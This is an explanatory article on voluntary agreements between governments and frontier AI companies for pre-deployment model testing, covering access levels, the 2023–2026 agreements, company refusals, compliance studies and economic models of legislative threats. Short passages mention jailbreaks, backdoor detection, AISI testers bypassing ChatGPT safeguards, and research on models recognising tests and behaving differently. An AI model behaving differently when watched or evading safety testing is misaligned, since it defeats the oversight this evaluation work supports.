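# What governments can do when AI companies refuse changes to voluntary agreements

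## What are the voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies?

Voluntary agreements between governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies are commitments that no statute requires and that a company can abandon without legal penalty. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company typically promises to test such a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and to let a government body run its own tests. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. The United States and Britain have no general law that requires companies to submit to it, so their government testers rely on companies agreeing to show them unreleased models.

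A company that stops honouring a voluntary agreement does not face the court order or damages that can follow a breach of contract, even if the agreement has signatures, defined terms and a start date. A licence permits an activity that would otherwise be unlawful, so the company has to satisfy a regulator before it acts. A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. Voluntary agreements, contracts, licences and statutes also differ in who can change them, which matters when a government wants more than it first asked for.

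| Form | Whose consent a change needs | What refusing the change costs the company in law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Both sides | Nothing |
| Contract | Both sides | Nothing, so long as it keeps to the old terms |
| Licence | Usually the regulator's alone, within limits in the law | Possibly the right to carry on the activity |
| Statute | The legislature's | Fines or other penalties |

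A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement publicly, or it can remain in name but do less, for example by sending testers a model three days before launch instead of three weeks, or by refusing one test and accepting the rest. The government body cannot go to court over either. The company is restrained instead by its reputation, its hopes of government business, the usefulness of the testers' findings, and the chance that officials will use some other legal power. Governments are equally free to leave. Confidentiality clauses are a partial exception because they can be legally binding. An agreement may therefore legally require officials to keep a company's secrets while leaving the company free to stop sharing them.

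### Levels of model access

How much a government learns from testing depends on model access, meaning what the company lets a tester reach. At the lowest level, the tester can only put questions to the finished model and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Black-box access lets a tester find out what an ordinary customer could get from the model and whether its refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. But if the model declines to write malicious software, the tester can't easily tell whether it is incapable of writing it or has been trained to decline.

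To separate those possibilities, a company can supply a version with reduced safeguards. Sometimes this is a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Sometimes the company switches off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The tester can then measure the ability itself, which matters because safeguards fail and a thief who stole the model could remove them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) still classes a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the tester sees only its outputs. It also classes raw chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, as black-box access. This reasoning can expose risks that the final answer does not.

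Grey-box access, as the paper calls it, falls between seeing only a model's outputs and having full access. The tester can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, or can train it further without the company's filters. This lets the tester use more of the automated methods for provoking bad behaviour.

Access to a model's weights allows deeper testing. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and together with its code they are enough to run it. A tester with what the paper calls white-box access can follow the calculations inside the model and measure how small changes would alter its behaviour. This can help the tester search for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The paper cites earlier research that found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks.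 A tester who holds a copy of the weights can also run tests without the company seeing the questions. The danger for the company is that anyone who copies the weights has most of the product. One compromise is a clean room, an isolated environment in which the tester can examine sensitive material with less risk that it leaks.

Source code and training records show how the model was made. A tester could use them to learn whether the test questions had already appeared in the training data, which kinds of behaviour the training rewarded, and whether the company ran the safety checks it reported. A tester could not learn most of this from the weights, even with a full copy.

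### The agreements of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first prominent set of voluntary commitments, to the Biden White House. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those then on the market, and were to last until regulation covered much the same issues. They gave no government agency the right to test anything, and companies have kept them unevenly.

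Voluntary agreements began to include government testing in November 2023, when governments and leading AI companies endorsed a plan at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Governments would have a role in testing new models before and after release, but the plan had no legal force. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework naming the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set these thresholds themselves. They made a looser commitment on outside testing, which was to explain how governments and other outsiders, if any, took part in assessing the risks.

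Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the time of the Bletchley summit. AISI is a government research body that tests frontier models with the companies' consent. It cannot compel companies to give it access, and in 2026 it lost some of the access it had.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set up a framework for NIST to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company.

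CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the parties had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI did not publish the changes. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI therefore regularly gets more than the black-box access that most outside evaluators have, though the announcement does not mention weights, source code or training records.

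### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft went much further and would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The outlet reported that Trump scrapped a planned signing on 21 May out of concern for America's lead in AI.

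The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a company can ask whether a model still under development is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government may therefore get access well before any public launch.

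The order explicitly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in the voluntary arrangement: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

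Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that laboratories are invited to take. Staff from leading technology companies went over it at the White House on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

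As of early November, the public had not seen the framework's text. It was still unreleased on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had by then sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration gave its refusal in a letter dated 30 October.

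Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index attached to that letter. The index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft of the executive order, and 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a covered model early. The first of these 28 records dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. When asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to the draft order, which is consistent with Just Security's observation that the order invokes no existing statutory power over releases.

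Some observers doubt that the framework is still voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar view. Their case rests mainly on events in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market and OpenAI then limited a release at the government's request. These events are good evidence of pressure on the companies, but the pressure came from export law, and a company that declined to join the framework would still break no rule in the order. The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, and Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally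 binding' safety commitments*.

### How an agreement changes

The most visible way to change an agreement is to renegotiate it, as CAISI did with its 2024 partners. A company that dislikes the new terms can refuse to sign, and the old terms then continue until they expire or one side withdraws. The government can threaten to end the agreement, but ending it would mean giving up the access the government already has.

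Agencies often ask for more under an existing agreement instead of changing its text. A promise of access to "major new models" does not specify whether the tester gets a version without safeguards, how many weeks access lasts, or whether it includes the weights. NIST describes its 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Flexible wording lets officials make new requests without renegotiating, but it also lets a company answer that a request falls outside what it agreed to. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants in the new framework may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attack tests. A company can decline to answer any of these questions and remain a participant in good standing.

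In June 2026, such a request led OpenAI to limit the initial launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The company had planned an open launch, but officials asked for the change after it previewed the model to them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". The executive order offered a process for choosing early partners, but it did not oblige companies to hold back a public release, and the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI could have refused without breaching any published undertaking, though the government had just acted against Anthropic.

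A government can also adopt a new standard without companies' agreement. The NSA's director can lower the score at which a model counts as covered, or officials can add a harder test to the classified benchmark. Companies may still have a say while the standard is being drafted. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described such negotiations a month before the framework was complete. Once the standard is settled, a company can refuse when officials ask to apply it, either by not submitting its model or by submitting it and releasing it whatever the result. Not submitting works best before launch, when testers have no other way to access the model. After launch, an agency can buy access like any other customer and test the model itself.

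## What do companies refuse, and why?

Companies seldom turn down a government's request outright. More often they give access only after a model's release, give less than officials asked for, or interpret a promise so that it does not cover the model in question. Sometimes a company stops sharing models it used to share. Outsiders can easily notice and criticise an open refusal, but they may take months to discover that access was late or partial.

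### The 2023 request for model weights

Britain met an open refusal at the start of its testing programme. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and each agreed to let the government test models before release. Sunak announced this the next month as "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. Access could have meant a copy of the weights, a model running on government computers secure enough for classified questions, or just a link to a model on the company's own machines.

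Officials asked AI companies for their model weights, and the companies would not consider it. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and they expected other governments to demand the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Meta was just as open in refusing to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and so was Anthropic in taking its stand against the Pentagon in their dispute over military use of its models.

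Britain ended up with narrower access than it had asked for. Testers at what became AISI would connect to models on the companies' servers. Some researchers worried that company staff could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and they ask about harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. Asking about substitutes is a reasonable way to measure general skill, but it can't show whether a model contains a particular secret.

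The refusal did little harm to the tests Britain was planning in 2023, but it affected what officials asked for later. They came to believe that keeping the companies friendly was very important, because antagonising them would risk the access AISI relied on. Officials who think this way will hold back some requests, so a count of refusals understates how much companies withhold.

### Access after release instead of before

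At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak said AISI would be ready to assess the next generation of models "before they're deployed next year". He said the companies attending had granted Britain "privileged access", though UKTN (2023) found it unclear whether the arrangement was binding. In 2024 AISI reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, but its published results came from models that were already public. It described "real engagement" from the companies on pre-deployment testing. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No company had publicly refused pre-deployment testing, but it was far from routine.

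Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the usual model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had submitted the model to AISI, as it had with earlier generations of Gemini, and Google did not answer in its statement. Google published a model card with only a brief section on safety 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

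In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI UK (2025), an activist group, organised and published. They accused the company of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in Seoul. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what they wanted from Google:

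- a definition of deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible
- a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations of every future model
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of their tests

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and said Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it.

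The parliamentarians had a good case on publication, since Google had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to explain any part outsiders played in testing. Google did not promise in Seoul to give AISI models before launch, but Google DeepMind had agreed to that with Sunak in 2023, and late access is hard to reconcile with that agreement. AISI could still find flaws in Gemini 2.5 Pro after launch, but the public was already using it.

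AISI's access improved for a time after this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it Mythos, a model it had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and that it published findings six days after Anthropic announced it. The next month AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing for high-risk abilities. Even so, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

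### Narrow readings and withdrawals

Tulsee Doshi, a senior director on Gemini, said in April 2025 that Google had not published the model card because the release was "experimental", and that it would do so when the model was ready for its production launch. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians objected that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not release Google from its obligations.

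OpenAI also relied on a definition when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI had a stronger argument than Google, since the White House commitments of 2023 did not cover weaker models and Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins". In both cases, the company alone decided what its promise covered, and no government body had the authority to overrule it.

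Companies find it harder to disguise a withdrawal from testing. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

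### How companies scored on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often companies keep their promises, which individual cases don't show. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, covers all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

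The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored one point if its published documents showed that it met an indicator, and zero otherwise.

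The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, and then searched for more with Perplexity, an AI search service. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

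The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The averages for individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
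| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking models to find flaws before release | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper has two figures for weight protection because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Weight protection ranks last with either figure. Marking AI-generated content has the top score, but that score includes points given automatically to companies that make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

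Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through their 2024 testing agreements with what is now CAISI. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing. Companies might have done some of these things without a promise, so self-interest may partly explain the high scores.

The study's main limit is that it counts only public disclosure. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything about how they complied, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. This limit matters most for the protection of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is stronger evidence that companies fell short, since a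 reward scheme can't work if outsiders don't know about it.

Wang and colleagues also criticised the commitments themselves for not specifying what would count as keeping them. Meta, for instance, claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and require regular public reports. More precise wording would make narrow readings harder to defend, but companies would still be free to refuse.

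### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Companies sometimes refuse for security reasons, which better arrangements for testers could address. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, worked with a taskforce of specialists from AI companies, testing organisations and the security field to propose such arrangements. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that testers get only the access and data a test needs, and only for a limited time. It combines technical controls with procedures and contracts, and includes a matrix for weighing levels of access against security risks. It also recommends that security concerns not block evaluations critical to safety.

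The risk of theft is a strong reason for a company not to hand over a copy of its model's weights, which is what Britain asked for in 2023. A copy in a government building gives thieves another target, and the company can't check how well officials guard it. The objection is much weaker if the weights never leave the company. Testers could examine them in a clean room at the company's site, with a time limit and a record of what they did. A dishonest or careless tester could still do damage, but so could one of the company's employees.

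The companies also worried that giving their weights to one government would set a precedent for others, "democratic or not" as TIME put it. Better security can't remove that worry, because a company that lets British officials inspect its weights may have trouble explaining to a government it trusts less why that government can't inspect them too.

**Trade secrets.** Companies may refuse to share source code and training records because a competitor could learn from them how to build a similar model. Testers can limit this risk by asking narrow questions about the records instead of taking whole files. Confidentiality clauses add legal protection. AISI already keeps many of its results private, partly to protect intellectual property.

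What people remember is harder to control. AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its staff call their work there a "tour of duty", which suggests they may return to industry. Conflict-of-interest rules help to some extent. For example, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. But no technical control can make a former official forget how a company trained its model. This risk is a better reason to limit who sees the records than to withhold them from everyone.

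**Staff time.** A company, especially a small developer, could plausibly object that its engineers have to set up access for testers, answer their questions and fix what they find. This objection explains little in the cases above. Google did not cite it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Doshi said the company had already run its safety tests when it released the model. Shared tools can also reduce the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Engineers who have connected a model to Inspect once should find the next government's request easier.

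Companies may refuse changes when governments make conflicting demands. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, has warned that companies could face overlapping tests with confusing and inconsistent standards. RUSI has proposed a common vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which would let a company prepare one package for each level. Governments can also test together, as the British and American institutes did with a version of Claude.

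For now, the burden seems smaller than the number of institutes suggests, because only one government body outside the United States received Mythos. Political conflict between governments is a harder problem. When Washington asked companies to withhold models from Britain in September 2026, the two governments wanted incompatible things, and a shared standard would not have settled which one the companies should obey.

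**Doubt about the tests.** A company might reasonably object to delaying a launch for tests that can't show whether a model is safe, and AISI accepts that they can't. Irving told TIME that the science is not strong enough to rule out all risks, and AISI does not certify models as safe. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would complicate testing.

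But the tests are good at finding particular faults. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, even if a failed one proves little. Irving also thought that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take far more resources, and experiments that outsiders did not have enough access to run. Doubt about the tests is therefore partly a reason to give testers more access.

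Competition probably explains some refusals better than any of these objections. Google said it was rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro widely to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". A company that waits for a government test risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Security arrangements don't remove that risk, but governments could reduce it by testing faster or by requiring every company to wait.

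### What AISI still cannot see

In January 2025 AISI could not examine the weights of frontier models for dangers because it lacked the access, equipment and expertise. Access alone would not have solved the problem immediately. Irving said that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could be done only inside the companies, and that AISI would "ask again, more intensely" for weights if it came to need them.

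Sixteen months later, The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how companies train and create their top models. The researchers could find that a model gave dangerous answers but couldn't trace the cause in its training. They also depended on the companies to fix the problems. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models, said developers try to fix what it finds and "report something back to us". AISI often does not publish whether the developers have acted, so the public can't tell which warnings a company ignored.

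Irving has since left AISI, so someone else will have to make any new request for weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the witness list for a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, lists him as chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

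## When does the threat of a law make a company agree?

A legislative threat is a signal that a government will pass a law unless companies do what it asks. For example, a government with no legal right to see a company's source code can threaten to pass a law granting that right. In the late 1990s, economists modelled such threats to explain why polluters signed voluntary agreements to clean up, and most of the evidence still comes from pollution. That evidence applies imperfectly to AI, because a regulator can measure a factory's emissions more easily than it can check what an AI company has withheld from testers. But both cases involve a government making a demand, a company that would rather refuse, and a legislature that may or may not act.

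### The bargaining model

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered a regulator negotiating with a single polluter over how much pollution it would cut. If the talks failed, the legislature might impose a law, with a probability that neither side could change. In simplified form, the company compares the cost of the demand (V) with the cost of the law (M) multiplied by the chance that the law passes (p). It accepts if

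V ≤ p × M

Suppose an AI company estimates that letting government testers read its source code would cost it £20 million, including the risk that trade secrets leak. A testing law would cost it £100 million. (These figures are invented.) The company then does better by agreeing if it thinks the law has more than a 20% chance of passing. At 30%, refusing has an expected cost of £30 million, so the company lets the testers in. If an election then halves the chance to 15%, the expected cost of refusing falls to £15 million, and the company says no.

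Companies also care about how soon they would have to pay a cost. Suppose this company treats a cost a year away as 80% as serious as the same cost today. A law that would cost it £100 million then counts as £80 million if it is a year away and £64 million if it is two years away.

| Chance of a law | Delay | Expected cost of refusing | Response to a £20 million demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | £30 million | Accept |
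| 15% | None | £15 million | Refuse |
| 30% | One year | £24 million | Accept |
| 30% | Two years | £19.2 million | Refuse |

Two years is quick for a major statute. A company racing to release the next model before its rivals may also discount the future more steeply than this, because it could care more about getting ahead now than about a later penalty.

The threat also limits how much the government can ask for. A company facing a 30% chance of a law that would immediately cost it £100 million will give up at most £30 million to avoid it. If the company expects sharing its weights to cost £50 million, it will refuse unless officials can raise the chance of the law to 50% or threaten one that would cost it more. The limit also covers what the company has already agreed to. If its current agreement costs it £15 million and a request for code would add £20 million, the total is £35 million,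 and the company would do better to leave the agreement and risk the law. A government can therefore lose access it already has by asking for more, as British officials feared they might.

A company's refusal need not end the bargaining. Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed in a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that with a single company there is always a deal that benefits both sides, but how much the company gives depends on how likely a law is. A strong enough threat can produce, but does not guarantee, the amount of clean-up that is best for society. With a weak threat, the government gets a smaller deal. Britain's retreat in 2023 from seeking model weights to accepting a chat interface fits this prediction, although its planned tests did not need the weights.

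A law that binds every company removes the advantage that rivals gain by refusing to cooperate. A company that already cooperates may therefore lose little from the law, or even welcome it, in which case threatening the company with the law would achieve nothing.

The formula also assumes that a deal removes the risk of a law. If the company expects a deal to lower that risk only from 30% to 15%, it would be paying £20 million to avoid an expected cost of £15 million. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a comparison of pollution agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, argues that firms are unlikely to make the effort if they think later changes in the rules could destroy its benefits. A government that wants a concession must therefore convince the company that a law will follow if it refuses but not if it agrees.

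### Lobbying, weak promises and free-riding

Companies can lobby to make a law less likely. In Glachant (2003), *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a contest between a polluters' lobby and a green lobby. In the example, if £4 million of lobbying would cut the chance of an immediate law from 30% to 15%, refusing would cost the company £19 million (£4 million for lobbying plus £15 million in expected costs from the law). That is less than the £20 million cost of meeting the demand, so the company would lobby and refuse. If the lobbying cost £6 million, refusing would cost £21 million and the company would agree.

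A harsher bill can be a weaker threat if it is less likely to pass. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) describes a model by Lyon and Maxwell in which a law becomes less likely as its cost to polluters rises, presumably because they fight it harder. If doubling the cost of the testing law to £200 million cut its chance of passing to 9%, the expected cost of refusing would fall from £30 million to £18 million. That threat would be too weak to win access to the code, which the milder bill would have won.

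Lobbyists may also weaken a bill instead of blocking it. In Glachant's 2004 model, the polluter offers campaign contributions to a pivotal legislator, who weighs them against the public's welfare. The legislature always passes a law, but the more the legislator values the contributions, the less the law requires. If the government could enforce a voluntary agreement, the polluter would accept stricter terms than those in the weakened law, because agreeing would save it the money it would have spent on lobbying.

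A company can also avoid a law by making a small promise before anyone threatens it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must pay to organise before they can press for a law. Suppose a law would be worth £12 million to a group of campaigners and a campaign would cost them £10 million. They would go ahead, for a net gain of £2 million. If companies first volunteer changes worth £3 million to the group, a law would add only £9 million, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The campaigners gain £3 million instead of £2 million, but anyone else who would have gained from the stricter law loses out.

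Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to release fewer toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. This is good evidence that firms respond to their political surroundings, but membership may also reflect customers and employees who care about pollution, so the study can't isolate the effect of a possible law.

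A company's early voluntary step can also weaken the government's position in a later negotiation. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2011) models a firm that cuts some pollution before the regulator acts. The early cut benefits society if the regulator can only use mandatory rules, but harms it if the regulator then chooses a voluntary agreement. An AI company that publishes its own safety policy may gain a similar advantage, because officials who ask for more must show that the remaining improvement is worth a dispute.

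When a bill would cover several companies, all of them benefit if the government drops it, including those that conceded nothing. If four of five developers open their code and the government shelves its bill, the fifth avoids a £100 million law without opening its own. It may also release models sooner while the others wait for testers. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others go first, and Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

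A government could announce that a single refusal will trigger the law. Each company would know that its own answer mattered, but the law would also punish the companies that had agreed. In a model of companies that adjust their behaviour over time, Passa and Xepapadeas (2004) found that a regulator can get every company to join and comply by committing in advance to fixed probabilities of legislation and inspection, or by choosing suitable legal limits and fines.

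*Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory experiments on a related problem, in which a regulator can measure the pollution in a body of water but can't tell who caused it. The outcome depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate. Frontier AI developers are few enough to talk to one another easily, which should make free-riding easier to overcome than in an industry with thousands of firms, although a newcomer could still stay out of an agreement.

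### After the company signs

The threat of a law has to remain after a company signs an agreement, because in Glachant's 2004 model the government can punish a broken promise only by going back to the legislature, which takes time. A polluter keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the eventual law, including the cost of lobbying over it. It will sign any agreement, however strict, because signing delays the law even if it plans to break its promise.

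By this reasoning, a company that faces a law two years away would do better to agree to show its code and then stall than to refuse openly. This may be one reason why AI companies seldom refuse outright. Because a company has reason to sign and then stall, its signature is poor evidence that a threat has worked.

The government's task is harder because it doesn't know how heavily a company discounts the future. In Glachant's model, fewer companies comply with a stricter agreement, so the regulator has to weigh strictness against the chance of compliance, and legislation is sometimes the better choice. The published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), concludes that unenforceable agreements can serve the public better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Among frontier AI developers,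 very effective lobbying is probably more common than a low discount rate.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation by industry in European environmental policy. Eckert and Héritier (2007) define the "shadow of hierarchy" as the credible threat of legislation, executive intervention or court rulings. In the 2008 study, Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves, but that once the firms had prevented the law, they carried out their promises under only weak control. They attribute the difference in performance between the two sectors they studied to market incentives. If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep the promises that also help them sell their products, and officials will have to monitor whether they keep the rest.

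A government may also choose a voluntary agreement because it can't get anything stronger. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that agreements with polluters may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. On this view, a company offered voluntary terms may conclude that a law is unlikely.

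Research on pollution mostly suggests that threats matter. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's methods, found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, whereas the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes it as a widespread assumption that companies regulate themselves only under a credible threat, but a growing number of American companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration was rejecting mandatory limits.

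### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes combining persuasion with punishment in a pyramid of options for regulators. Persuasion is at the wide base, because the regulator tries it first and uses it most. If a company refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

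Starting with the mildest measures keeps the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway. Escalating deals with companies that take advantage of a patient regulator. The most severe sanction matters even if the regulator almost never uses it. If a company knows that officials will never revoke its licence, it can ignore that threat and hold out against the next most severe sanction. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions so that it can match its response to the refusal. A regulator that can only close a company will not do so over a test that started two weeks late, and the company knows this.

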